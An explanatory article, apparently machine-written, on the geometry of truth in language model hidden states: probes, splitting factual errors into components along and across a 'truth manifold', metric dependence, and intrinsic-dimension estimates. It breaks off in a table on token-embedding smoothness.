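# The truth manifold in language models: errors parallel and perpendicular to the set of accurate states

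## Hidden states, true statements and surfaces in high-dimensional space

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It turns the text into long lists of numbers, and each list can serve as the coordinates of a point in space. Under the truth manifold hypothesis, the points that encode accurate content lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A mistake then has a direction as well as a size. It can shift a point along the surface, away from it, or both.

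The picture is of practical interest because models state falsehoods as fluently as facts, so the wording of an answer reveals little about whether it is true. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that names Sydney, rather than Canberra, as the capital of Australia, and ask whether anything inside the model indicates the error.

### From text to hidden states

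A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the arithmetic of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. The running total for each token, called the residual stream, is the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far. Attention, a component of each layer, carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at the end of a sentence can hold information about the whole sentence. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability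 for every possible next token.

A hidden state, or activation, is the content of the residual stream at one layer and one token position. Elhage and colleagues say it consists of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. LLaMA-2-13B, which Meta released in 2023, has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers per state. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 400 hidden states, each a point in a 5,120-dimensional space.

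The individual numbers in a hidden state have no special significance. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, and adjust the model's weights to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Rotation changes the coordinates but preserves distances, angles and shapes, which is a good reason to look for truth in directions and surfaces rather than in individual numbers.

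### Collecting states for true and false statements

Studying how a model encodes truth requires hidden states from statements that differ in truth and little else. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) filled in templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" to make true and false statements. They ran each statement through a LLaMA-2 model and saved one hidden state per statement.

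Marks and Tegmark used patching to decide which hidden state to save. They gave the model a prompt that ended in the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked for a verdict of TRUE or FALSE. Then they replaced one hidden state at a time with the matching state from a prompt about Toronto, for which the claim is true, and measured how far the verdict moved. Three groups of states mattered: one over the city's name, one near the output that already encoded the verdict, and one over the end of the statement and the full stop after it. They took the third group to hold information about the statement as a whole. For LLaMA-2-13B they chose the full stop at layer 15. When they used the last word instead, the states sometimes clustered by word, so that all the statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether they were true or false.

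A subtler problem is that true sentences also tend to be likely ones. In LLaMA-2-70B, the log probability of a city statement had a correlation of 0.85 with its truth. For the same statements with "not" inserted, the correlation was −0.63, because the model still rates France the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". A detector that tracked only likelihood would do well on the plain statements and fail on the negated ones. Marks and Tegmark therefore included both kinds of statement, along with a set of nonfactual texts that differ only in how probable their last token is.

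Cho and colleagues built their main comparison from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions aimed at common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. They fed a model the same question once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and read the state at the last token. Both members of a pair share a question, so the effects of topic and difficulty largely cancel out. Cho and colleagues label a slightly different property from Marks and Tegmark, who restrict truth to declarative statements. Under that definition, the string "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value.

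### Probes and how to score them

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property, here truth, from hidden states. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the state *h* by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and returns a score:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

The weights *w* form a vector in the same space as the hidden states, and this vector is a candidate truth direction, a direction along which true and false statements separate. Logistic regression finds *w* by adjusting it until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. Subtracting the average false state from the average true one also gives a candidate and takes less computation. The two methods can give different directions. Marks and Tegmark explain that if the statements also vary in another feature whose direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression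 tilts *w* to avoid interference from that feature. The tilted probe may classify statements well without pointing along the truth direction.

The standard measure of success is the AUC, or AUROC, which is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two true statements the scores 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones 0.7 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the ranking is backwards, which can happen when a direction from one dataset points the wrong way on another. The AUC means little if the probe was trained on the test material, so Cho and colleagues put all answers to a given question in either the training set or the test set.

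A high AUC shows that the information is present in the hidden state and easy to read, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test for use by steering, which means adding to the hidden states or editing them while the model runs and checking whether the output changes.

### Prepared text and the model's own text

The experiments that read a state from a finished statement or answer use teacher forcing, in which the researcher feeds the model a prepared text and reads its states without having it generate anything. In free generation, the model writes the answer one token at a time, and each token it chooses becomes part of the input for the next.

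Teacher forcing gives clean labels and neatly matched pairs. Cho and colleagues call it the right setting for asking whether a model encodes correctness, but say that people don't deploy models in this setting. In free generation, someone has to judge each answer afterwards, usually with another program, and the choice of judge can change the measured performance considerably. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, object that synthetic statements lack realism, which limits what they reveal about text the model generates itself. However, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, applied a linear classifier to the tokens that carry the exact answer and report detecting models' errors better than earlier techniques did. So the signal is still present outside teacher forcing, but a number from one setting is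 poor evidence about the other, because a state that separates two sentences somebody else wrote may not look the same when the model is making its own mistake.

### Directions, surfaces and a walker on the Earth

Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its hidden states, and how far a state lies along that direction gives the strength of the concept.

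The hypothesis has a good deal of support in the case of truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) cites a growing body of work in which truth is linearly readable, but notes that the mechanism remains unclear. Other concepts fit the hypothesis less well. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, collects cases in which language models arrange months and days of the week in loops, and historical years along a smooth curve. A loop suits the months because December adjoins January, and a straight line would put them at opposite ends.

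Loops and curves are simple examples of manifolds. A manifold is a set of points that looks like flat space when viewed close enough to any point on it. The Earth's surface, for example, is curved, but a small patch of it looks flat. A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. The Earth's surface has intrinsic dimension two (latitude and longitude), although the space around it has three dimensions. The loop of months has intrinsic dimension one.

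At any point on the Earth's surface, the directions that run along the ground, such as north, east and their combinations, are called tangent directions. The direction at right angles to all of them, straight up or down, is the normal. On a smooth Earth, a walker who ends up one kilometre east of the hut she was heading for has the wrong longitude but the right altitude, so her error is tangent. If a balloon carries her one kilometre above the hut, her error is normal. An altimeter would detect only the normal error.

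Because the ground curves, a tangent line stays close to it only for short distances. A straight line along the tangent at the hut is about eight centimetres above the ground after one kilometre and nearly 800 metres above it after 100 kilometres. A step of any length along the normal ends that same distance from the ground. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) applies the same contrast to the actions of a learning agent, with no language model involved. In that setting, small tangent steps preserve the fit to the manifold to first order, while normal steps worsen it in proportion to their length.

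If hidden states in a space of 5,120 dimensions lay on a ten-dimensional surface, each point would have ten independent tangent directions and 5,110 normal ones, so a push in a random direction would be almost entirely normal to the surface. Goodfire shows what may happen when a state leaves its surface, using a small model that predicts images of a car in a valley. The states for the car's positions form a curve. When the researchers moved a state along the curve, the predicted car rolled smoothly over the hill, but when they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the image became garbled or the car jumped to another place. A car's position is much simpler than truth, and the demonstration establishes only that a network can behave badly when its states leave their surface.

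### The central idea

Two surfaces matter for errors in a language model. The activation manifold, *M*, is the set of hidden states that ordinary text produces, whether the text is true or false. The accurate set, *T*, or truth manifold, is the part of *M* whose states encode accurate content. The target state, *h\**, is the accurate state for a particular input. If an error moves a hidden state off one of these surfaces, the state's distance from that surface may be enough to detect the error without knowing the right answer. Distance can't reveal an error that leaves the state on the surface, and a correction that only returns states to the surface would not fix it.

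Whether an error moves a state off the surface depends on which surface is meant. Let *M* be the surface of states that ordinary text produces, *T* the surface of accurate states within it, and *h\** the state that correctly answers the question. A false but ordinary sentence may produce a state that is on *M* but off *T*. A test that measures only distance from *M* would miss this error, but a probe trained on labelled examples of truth may detect it. An error is harder to detect when the state is on *T* but away from *h\**, because the model then encodes something accurate that does not answer the question. Splitting an error into parts parallel and perpendicular to *T* makes these distinctions exact.

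Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, comes closest to stating the idea directly, though for sentence embeddings rather than hidden states. A sentence embedding is a single vector that a separate encoder computes for a whole text. Marín defines a plausibility region around each question, which contains the embeddings of answers that fit the topic, vocabulary and sentence frame. An answer that explains the gene-editing tool CRISPR as a way to correct misfolded proteins uses vocabulary foreign to the topic, and this shifts its embedding in a way that a detector can pick up. An answer that gives Australia's capital as Sydney instead of Canberra fits the question as well as the right answer does, and its embedding is close to the right answer's. Marín attributes this to the encoder's training, which pulls together texts that occur in similar contexts whether or not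 they are true. He presents the inseparability of such pairs as a working hypothesis. It may not hold for hidden states, since language models are trained differently from sentence encoders.

The earlier *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes the hidden state as moving along a manifold fixed by the current context. Errors that stay on this manifold, such as choosing a synonym, are harmless. An error at a key token moves the state onto the manifold of a different context, and the text continues fluently but incorrectly. For Marín, by contrast, the wrong answers that escape detection are the ones inside the region. Both accounts can hold because the first describes a separate manifold for each context, while Marín's region includes every answer that sounds right. A jump between contexts could well end at another point of *M*.

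### An unsettled term

"Truth manifold" has no settled definition. In *The Energy of Falsehood*, Gautam, Talreja and Jha (2026) use the phrase for a surface learned by a text diffusion model, which restores sentences corrupted by noise. They train the model only on supported claims and assume that false claims lie off the surface, so that restoration moves them towards the nearest fact. For example, a claim that Rome fell in 2020 becomes a claim that it fell in 476. This surface belongs to the diffusion model and is not a set of hidden states in the model whose errors are being studied. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of hallucination research, lists whether a "truthful subspace" exists in language models as an open question.

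Even for hidden states, "manifold" can refer to several objects. Cho and colleagues distinguish three: the surface on which activations lie, the flat subspace in which correct and incorrect answers separate best, and the subspace in which an intervention flips the predicted correctness. Only the first is a curved manifold, and it does not separate true from false.

Sources also define "truth" differently. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* describes the notion of truth that models encode as consistency with most training examples, while TruthfulQA counts popular misconceptions as errors. A falsehood that most of the training text repeats would therefore belong to the accurate set under the first definition but not the second.

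## Splitting an error into parallel and perpendicular parts

Splitting an error into two parts requires a target state to measure from, a surface, and a rule for measuring lengths and angles. Changing any of these can change the result for the same hidden state.

### Three nested objects

Suppose a model completes the sentence "The capital of Australia is ...". Its hidden state at one layer, at the end of the finished sentence, is a point in a *d*-dimensional space. Only states from the same layer and position can be compared. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) warn in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that two layers with the same number of coordinates may not share a coordinate system.

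The largest of the three objects is the activation manifold, *M*. *Mitigating Manifold Departure* (2026), a paper on models that take images as well as text, gives a workable definition, in which all but a small fraction δ of the states a model produces as it generates, without anyone editing them, lie within a small distance ε of *M*. Nobody has an equation for *M*, so the paper uses a bank of saved states instead and scores each new state by its distance from the bank. A state counts as off the manifold if it scores higher than all but a fraction δ of the saved ones.

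Normal generation includes normal mistakes, so most of a model's everyday errors may well be close to *M* by construction.

The accurate set, *T*, lies inside *M*, and the target state, *h\**, is a single point of *T*. In the example, *h\** is the state for "The capital of Australia is Canberra". A question can have several right answers, or one answer in several wordings, each with its own state. In those cases the choice of *h\** is partly a convention. Experiments with teacher forcing usually use the state for the prepared correct answer.

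Three wrong states, invented for illustration, show how the objects differ:

- A state that fits "The capital of New Zealand is Wellington" is accurate but answers another question. It is on *T*, some distance from *h\**.
- A state for "The capital of Australia is Sydney" comes from a well-formed false sentence. It is off *T* but still on *M*.
- A garbled state, such as the Canberra state plus a large random vector, matches no ordinary text. It is off *M*, and therefore off *T* as well.

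### The error and its two parts

The error is the vector that leads from the target state to the actual one:

*e* = *h* − *h\**

The tangent directions of a smooth *k*-dimensional surface at *h\** form a flat *k*-dimensional space, the tangent space. Let *v*₁, ..., *v*ₖ be tangent vectors of length one, each at right angles to all the others. The parallel component of the error is the sum of its projections onto these vectors:

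*Pe* = (*v*₁ · *e*) *v*₁ + ... + (*v*ₖ · *e*) *v*ₖ

The matrix *P* is the projector onto the tangent space. If the vectors *v*₁ to *v*ₖ are the columns of a matrix *V*, then *P* = *VV*ᵀ. The rest of the error is the perpendicular component, (*I* − *P*)*e*, where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. So

*e* = *Pe* + (*I* − *P*)*e*

|*e*|² = |*Pe*|² + |(*I* − *P*)*e*|²

The second line is Pythagoras's theorem. Because the squared lengths of the two components add up to the squared length of the error, we can measure the parallel share as a fraction of that total. For example, an error with a parallel component of length 3 and a perpendicular component of length 4 has length 5, so 9/25 of its squared length, or 36%, is parallel.

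Sometimes a surface comes as a set of equations instead of a set of tangent vectors. Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control*, work out the projector for this case as part of a method for protecting image classifiers. Suppose that *d* − *k* equations, written together as *f*(*h*) = 0, define the surface. Moving along the surface keeps *f* at zero, so the tangent directions are the ones that the derivative *f*′ sends to zero. The projector onto them is

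*P* = *I* − *f*′ᵀ(*f*′*f*′ᵀ)⁻¹*f*′

The subtracted term is the projector onto the directions in which *f* changes.

The unit circle in the plane is a simple example, with *d* = 2 and *k* = 1. Its equation is *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 0, and the derivative of the left side is (2*x*, 2*y*), which equals (2, 0) at *h\** = (1, 0). The formula then gives a projector that keeps the second coordinate of a vector and sets the first to zero. This is correct because the tangent to the circle at (1, 0) is vertical.

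### The tangent space and the nearest point

Splitting an error at *h\** requires knowing the target state, so it is a tool for analysis after the fact. Projecting *h* onto the nearest point on the surface is a different operation that requires only the surface, so a program could apply it without knowing the right answer.

In the circle example, let *h* = (0.9, 0.6). The error is (−0.1, 0.6), with length 0.608, and 97% of its squared length is parallel. Dividing *h* by its length projects it to the nearest point on the circle, (0.832, 0.555). This point is 0.580 from *h\**, so the projection removes less than 5% of the error's length.

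Now let *h* = (1.5, 0.1). The error is (0.5, 0.1), with length 0.510, and 96% of its squared length is perpendicular. Projecting *h* to the nearest point, (0.998, 0.067), reduces the error's length to 0.067. Both examples are illustrations, but for small errors in general, projection removes most of the perpendicular component and leaves most of the parallel one.

Subtracting the perpendicular component gives a slightly different result from projection. It takes the two states to (1, 0.6) and (1, 0.1), which lie on the tangent line but outside the circle. The results of the two operations are 0.174 apart in the first case and 0.034 apart in the second.

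Chen and colleagues prove a bound on this gap. Let ε now stand for the length of the error, and let σ be an upper limit on the second derivative of *f*, which measures how sharply the surface bends. They first rescale *f* so that the rows of *f*′ have length one and are at right angles to each other. For ε no larger than 1,

gap ≤ 4ε²σ(1 + 2σ)

The terms in their proof add up to somewhat more than this, so the constant is doubtful, but the dependence on ε² holds. On the circle, halving the first error to (−0.05, 0.3) reduces the gap from 0.174 to 0.046, about a quarter of its original size. The bound is very loose for errors of this size. With σ = 1, which is roughly right near the circle, it allows a gap of 4.4 for the first example, more than twice the circle's diameter. It guarantees agreement between the two operations only when the error is small relative to the bending of the surface,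 and the difference between a true sentence and a false one may not be that small.

The two operations give the most different results when a state moves far along a curved surface. The point (−1, 0) is on the circle, so its distance from the circle is zero, but its error from *h\** is (−2, 0), which is entirely perpendicular to the tangent at *h\**. Similarly, if *T* is curved, the New Zealand state could be on *T* and still have a large perpendicular component. A large perpendicular component at *h\** therefore doesn't establish that a state has left the surface. To establish that, one has to measure the state's distance from the surface.

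Chen and colleagues also show what happens when a network applies the correction at every layer. Their method pulls each state towards a surface learned from clean images, with a penalty *c* on large corrections. In the simplest case, every layer acts as a rotation or reflection. If *z* is the initial disturbance, the squared error after *t* layers is

α²ᵗ |*z*⊥|² + |*z*∥|², where α = *c*/(1 + *c*)

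In their experiments, *c* was 0.001, so α is also about 0.001. A single correction then removes 99.9% of the perpendicular component's length, while the parallel component passes through all the layers unchanged.

Removing the perpendicular part of an error can restore much of an image classifier's accuracy. Chen and colleagues altered the pixels of CIFAR-10 images to mislead a standard network, reducing its accuracy from 94.7% to zero. Their correction, which the attack was not designed to get around, restored accuracy to between 64% and 82%, depending on the type of alteration. With a less accurate surface, it restored accuracy only to between 40% and 54%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 92.8% to 83.0%. Adversarial pixel changes evidently have a large component off the surface. This is no reason to expect the same of factual mistakes, which come from a model's ordinary operation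 rather than from tampering.

In language models, the part of a state that is off a fitted surface can also be useful. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) tests the idea that hidden states are noisy points around a low-dimensional surface, so that moving them onto it should remove the noise. When each state was replaced with its reconstruction on the surface before the model's output layer, the loss rose by 2.4 nats, which divides the probability of the correct next token by about eleven on average. The paper attributes this to the projection discarding directions in which states vary little but which the output layer depends on.

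### Two parallel sheets

The simplest way to give truth a place in this geometry is to assume that it adds a fixed vector to the state:

*h* = *c* + *yg* + *n*

In this model, *c* encodes the content of the sentence, *y* is +1 if the sentence is true and −1 if it is false, *g* points along the truth direction, and *n* is noise. If the content vectors form a surface, adding *g* produces one copy of it and subtracting *g* produces another. True statements are near the first copy and false ones are near the second. The first copy is *T*, and *M* includes both.

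The two-sheet model is a special case of a common way to write hidden states, which Yao and colleagues give as a constant vector plus a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a coefficient. In the two-sheet model, one of those coefficients is the truth value. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes Marks and Tegmark's truth direction as separating statements across diverse topics, and two parallel sheets would produce such a direction.

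Under this model, the average true state minus the average false state is 2*g*, provided the two groups have the same average content. A single pair of sentences gives a less tidy result. The error of the Sydney state relative to the Canberra state is

*e* = (*c* for Sydney − *c* for Canberra) − 2*g* + difference in noise

The first term arises because the sentences name different cities. If the sheets are flat and *g* is at right angles to them, this term is parallel to *T* and the second is perpendicular. Adding 2*g* to the Sydney state would move it onto the true sheet, but it would still represent Sydney. A probe that responds only to *g* would then rate the state as true even though the answer was still wrong.

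The table below compares the three wrong states using four coordinates, with invented numbers. The first two coordinates represent the country and the city, the third is the truth value, and the fourth is zero for all ordinary text. The Canberra state is (0, 0, 1, 0). *T* consists of the states whose third coordinate is 1 and whose fourth is 0, and *M* consists of all states whose fourth coordinate is 0.

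| State | Error *e* | Parallel to *T* | Perpendicular to *T* | Parallel to *M* | Perpendicular to *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellington | (3, 2, 0, 0) | 3.61 | 0 | 3.61 | 0 |
| Sydney | (0, 0.5, −2, 0) | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.06 | 0 |
| Garbled | (0, 0, −1, 1.5) | 0 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The Sydney error has 94% of its squared length perpendicular to *T* and none perpendicular to *M*. The vector is the same in both cases, so describing errors as "perpendicular to the manifold" is incomplete without saying which manifold. The Wellington error is the longest of the three but has no component perpendicular to either *T* or *M*.

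The table also depends on *M* containing states with truth values between −1 and 1, perhaps for statements the model is unsure about. If *M* consisted only of two thin sheets, its tangent space at *h\** would equal that of *T*. The Sydney error would then be mostly perpendicular to both surfaces at *h\**, even though the state would end up on the other sheet of *M*. As with the far side of the circle, we could tell that the state was still on *M* only by measuring its distance from *M*.

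The labels also don't show by themselves whether a component is harmful. In *Frictional Q-Learning*, the normal part of a step is dangerous because it takes an agent away from the actions in its data. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for a different surface. Recurrent models read their input one symbol at a time while updating a stored state. The paper compares the spread of the model's states inside and outside *U*, the flat subspace in which the correct states differ from one another. In two designs, most of the spread was at first perpendicular to *U*, and the models failed as it shifted into *U*. Two other designs, whose updates depend on the current state, kept the spread within *U* small. The parallel component was the harmful one because *U* contains the directions that distinguish one answer from another,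 whereas *T* in the two-sheet model excludes the direction that distinguishes true from false.

### What chance predicts

A random push is almost entirely perpendicular to a low-dimensional surface. To put a number on this, suppose that an error is equally likely to point in any direction. Choose coordinate axes so that the first *k* span the tangent space and the remaining *d* − *k* are perpendicular to it. The squared length of the error is the sum of *d* squared coordinates. By symmetry, each of them has the same expected share of the total, 1/*d*, so the expected parallel share is

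expected |*Pe*|² / |*e*|² = *k*/*d*

Chen and colleagues obtain the same ratio for the overlap between a random classifier's normal vector and a flat subspace. For a 10-dimensional surface in a 4,096-dimensional space, a random error is expected to be 0.24% parallel and 99.76% perpendicular, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 percentage points.

So an error being mostly perpendicular, even 99% perpendicular, is not evidence that errors tend to leave the surface. The parallel share is informative when compared with the share expected by chance, rather than with the perpendicular share. In this setting, a parallel share of 5% would be about 20 times what chance predicts, even though 95% of the error would be perpendicular.

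A dispute about concept vectors concerned this kind of baseline. Park and colleagues had reported that certain concept vectors in language models are perpendicular. For example, they found that the vector from "animal" to "mammal" is nearly perpendicular to the vector for "animal". Golechha and colleagues replied in a 2025 blog post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, that such results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

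Park and colleagues answered in a forum discussion, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. They accepted that random vectors are nearly perpendicular, but only if the vectors vary equally in every direction. As a control, they replaced the parent concept, such as "animal", with a random one, and the right angle disappeared. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) considers this control largely uninformative because a random parent *r* is nearly perpendicular to the vector *m* for "mammal", which makes the dot product (*m* − *r*) · *r* close to −|*r*|² rather than zero.

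The expected parallel share of 0.24% assumes that errors vary equally in all directions. If they don't, the expected share is the variance of the errors within the tangent space divided by their total variance. For example, if the errors have 100 times as much variance in each of the 10 tangent directions as in each of the other 4,086, the expected share is 1,000/5,086, or about 20%. A researcher could get a fairer baseline from the model itself by splitting the differences between pairs of unrelated states in the same way, and then compare it with the split for true-false pairs.

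### Lengths and angles depend on the metric

The formulas above compute lengths and angles in the usual way, by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. A rule for computing lengths and angles is called a metric, and a network's outputs do not determine which metric to use.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, gives a short demonstration. Suppose that the next step of a network multiplies the hidden state by a weight matrix *W*. Replace every state *h* with *Dh*, where *D* is any invertible matrix, and replace *W* with *WD*⁻¹. The product is the same as before:

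(*WD*⁻¹)(*Dh*) = *Wh*

The network still computes the same outputs, but the inner product of two states *u* and *v* has changed from *u*ᵀ*v* to *u*ᵀ*Gv*, where *G* = *D*ᵀ*D*. A rotation leaves *G* equal to the identity matrix, so it preserves the split. Stretching some coordinates more than others does not. If *V* holds any set of independent tangent vectors, the projector that is correct for the new metric, written in the old coordinates, is

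*P* = *V*(*V*ᵀ*GV*)⁻¹*V*ᵀ*G*

For example, 94% of the Sydney error's squared length in the table is perpendicular to *T*. If the truth coordinate shrinks by a factor of ten, the error becomes (0, 0.5, −0.2, 0), and the perpendicular share falls to 14%. Stretching can also destroy right angles. In the plane, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. Multiplying the second coordinate by ten turns them into (1, 10) and (1, −10), which point in nearly opposite directions. An error that was entirely perpendicular to a surface running along (1, 1) now has 96% of its squared length parallel to the stretched surface.

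Cain tested the effect on two small image networks. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, he transformed the hidden states and adjusted the final weights to compensate. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of states, a measure of the angle between them, changed by 0.13 on average. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, it changed by 0.05. The ten nearest neighbours of a state also changed in both cases. On average, 72% of the distinct neighbours in the old and new lists combined appeared in both lists. The size of these changes depends on the transformation Cain chose, so they show that the problem exists, but not how large it is in practice.

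Language models have a similar freedom at their output. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how an invertible matrix can transform the final state without changing any next-token probability, as long as the output vectors, one for each token, change to match. Yao and colleagues show that inside the model, the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares, can undergo any invertible transformation in ordinary attention if their weights change together. Angles among these vectors therefore aren't properties of the function the model computes. The same change doesn't affect the residual stream, so this argument does not rule out measuring angles between hidden states.

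Some statements about errors depend less on the metric than others. Yao and colleagues sort common quantities by the transformations that preserve them. Any invertible linear transformation preserves whether a vector lies within a subspace, so the claim that an error lies wholly in the tangent space of *T* does not depend on the metric. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve right angles and the share of an error that is parallel. Only rotations and reflections preserve the length of the perpendicular component.

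A probe's scores are more robust to a change of coordinates than the split is. If the states change from *h* to *Dh*, changing the probe's weights from *w* to (*D*ᵀ)⁻¹*w* leaves every score, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. The truth direction *g* changes to *Dg*. So *w* and *g* can coincide in one coordinate system and point in different directions in another, and a probe's weights are not necessarily the normal direction of *T*. Retraining the probe on the new states may give a different result if the training penalises large weights, because that penalty depends on lengths.

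One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, and the geometry of those weights is a fact about the model people use. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that it is a fact about only a single training run until someone shows that the geometry is stable across several.

A researcher can also choose a metric deliberately, for example by whitening the states, which rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. Distance is then measured relative to how much the states normally vary, so a small displacement in a low-variance direction counts as large. This may be reasonable, since *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* found that the output layer needs such directions. If errors vary in the same way as the states, whitening also restores the chance baseline of *k*/*d*. However, Yao and colleagues cite an argument by Golechha and colleagues that whitening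 can itself make vectors nearly perpendicular, so a right angle found after whitening may be an artifact.

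## Whether hidden states lie near a manifold at all

An error has a parallel component only if the states lie near a surface with well-defined tangent directions. Fitting a surface to saved states can't show that they do, because a fitting program returns a surface for almost any set of points. Distances between states are better evidence, because they follow a predictable pattern on a smooth surface.

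### Counting dimensions from distances

Pick one state from a large sample and count the other states within a distance *r* of it. If the states lie evenly along a curve, the count grows in proportion to *r*. On a flat sheet it grows as *r*², and on a *k*-dimensional surface as *r* to the power *k*. In 2004, Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel turned this pattern into an estimator of intrinsic dimension. Let *r*₁ to *r*ₘ be the distances from the chosen state to its *m* nearest neighbours, in increasing order. In the form that Schulte and Rügamer (2026) give in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, the estimate is

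estimated *k* = (*m* − 1) / [ln(*r*ₘ/*r*₁) + ln(*r*ₘ/*r*₂) + ... + ln(*r*ₘ/*r*ₘ₋₁)]

The formula works because the logarithms average about 1/*k* when the neighbours fill a *k*-dimensional patch evenly. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) gives the full derivation, which assumes the patch is small enough to treat as flat.

With four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms are 1.39, 0.69 and 0.29. Their sum is 2.37, so the estimate is 3/2.37, or about 1.3, which is close to the correct value of 1 for a curve. With neighbours at 3.6, 3.8, 3.9 and 4, the sum is only 0.18 and the estimate is 16.5. Neighbours at nearly equal distances therefore suggest high dimension. Four neighbours give only a rough estimate. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses 20.

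Estimating a single dimension for a whole layer requires averaging the local estimates at its states. Levina and Bickel took the ordinary mean, but according to *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025), the maximum-likelihood answer is the harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals and inverts the result. If half the states have a local estimate of 10 and half have 40, the ordinary mean is 25 and the harmonic mean is 16, neither of which matches the estimate at any state.

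TwoNN, a common variant, uses only the two nearest neighbours. With it, *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a peak of about 19 to 22 dimensions in each of six models, whose hidden states are 768 to 2,048 numbers wide. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports 5 to 38 dimensions for widths of 768 to 4,096. The 8 to 12 dimensions that Cho and colleagues measured at their best probing layer fall in the same range. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (2026) also reports estimates far below the width for last-token states from 50,000 Wikipedia passages, in models that were all over 3,500 wide.

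### What the estimates measure

Schulte and Rügamer doubt that these numbers are intrinsic dimensions. The estimators underestimate high dimensions, and on simulated surfaces the shortfall grew rapidly with the dimension. Schulte and Rügamer also use a theorem to show that the shortfall isn't consistent, so the estimates can't be used to compare layers either. Nearly every operation in a network is Lipschitz, which means that it can't stretch the distance between two points by more than a fixed factor. A Lipschitz operation can't raise a set's intrinsic dimension, so the true dimension can't increase from one layer to the next. Yet in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, the estimates from 10,000 Wikipedia prompts rose in the early layers.

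The estimates rise in the early layers because near and far neighbours move away from a state by similar amounts, which brings the ratios between their distances closer to one. Adding 4 to each distance in the first example above raises the estimate from 1.3 to 3.4. Schulte and Rügamer also found that the estimates rise and fall with an entropy measure of how evenly the states' variance is spread over different directions, and they propose reading the estimates as a sign of that spread.

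They add that the true dimension of a language model's states is zero, because the states form a finite set of points. A model has a finite vocabulary, so texts of limited length can produce only finitely many hidden states. The activation manifold *M* is therefore an idealisation, a surface that the states lie close to but do not fill.

Both results concern the limit of ever smaller neighbourhoods, but errors have a definite size. A ribbon one millimetre wide is two-dimensional, but points scattered along it ten centimetres apart look like points on a curve. If a layer stretched the ribbon to a metre wide, the estimated dimension would rise from one to two, though the true dimension would still be two. An estimate of 20 may therefore describe hidden states fairly well at the spacing of the sample, but it may not hold at other distances.

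### Irregular neighbourhoods among token embeddings

*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) directly tests the smoothness of token embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model looks up for its input tokens before the first layer. The null hypothesis is that the tokens around a given token lie on a smooth surface that bends only gently. If so, plotting the logarithm of the number of tokens within a radius of that token against the logarithm of the radius gives a straight line whose slope is the surface's dimension. A change of slope significant at the 0.001 level rejects the hypothesis for that token.

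They also tested a looser assumption, that the tokens form a fibre bundle. This assumption allows the slope to fall as the radius grows, and only a rise refutes it. The narrow ribbon fits this assumption because it looks two-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from further away.

| Model | Tokens | Tokens rejecting a smooth surface | Share | Median dimension, smaller radii | Median dimension, larger radii |
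|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 0.14% | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0.10% | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 0.12% | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0.11% | 108 | 5 |

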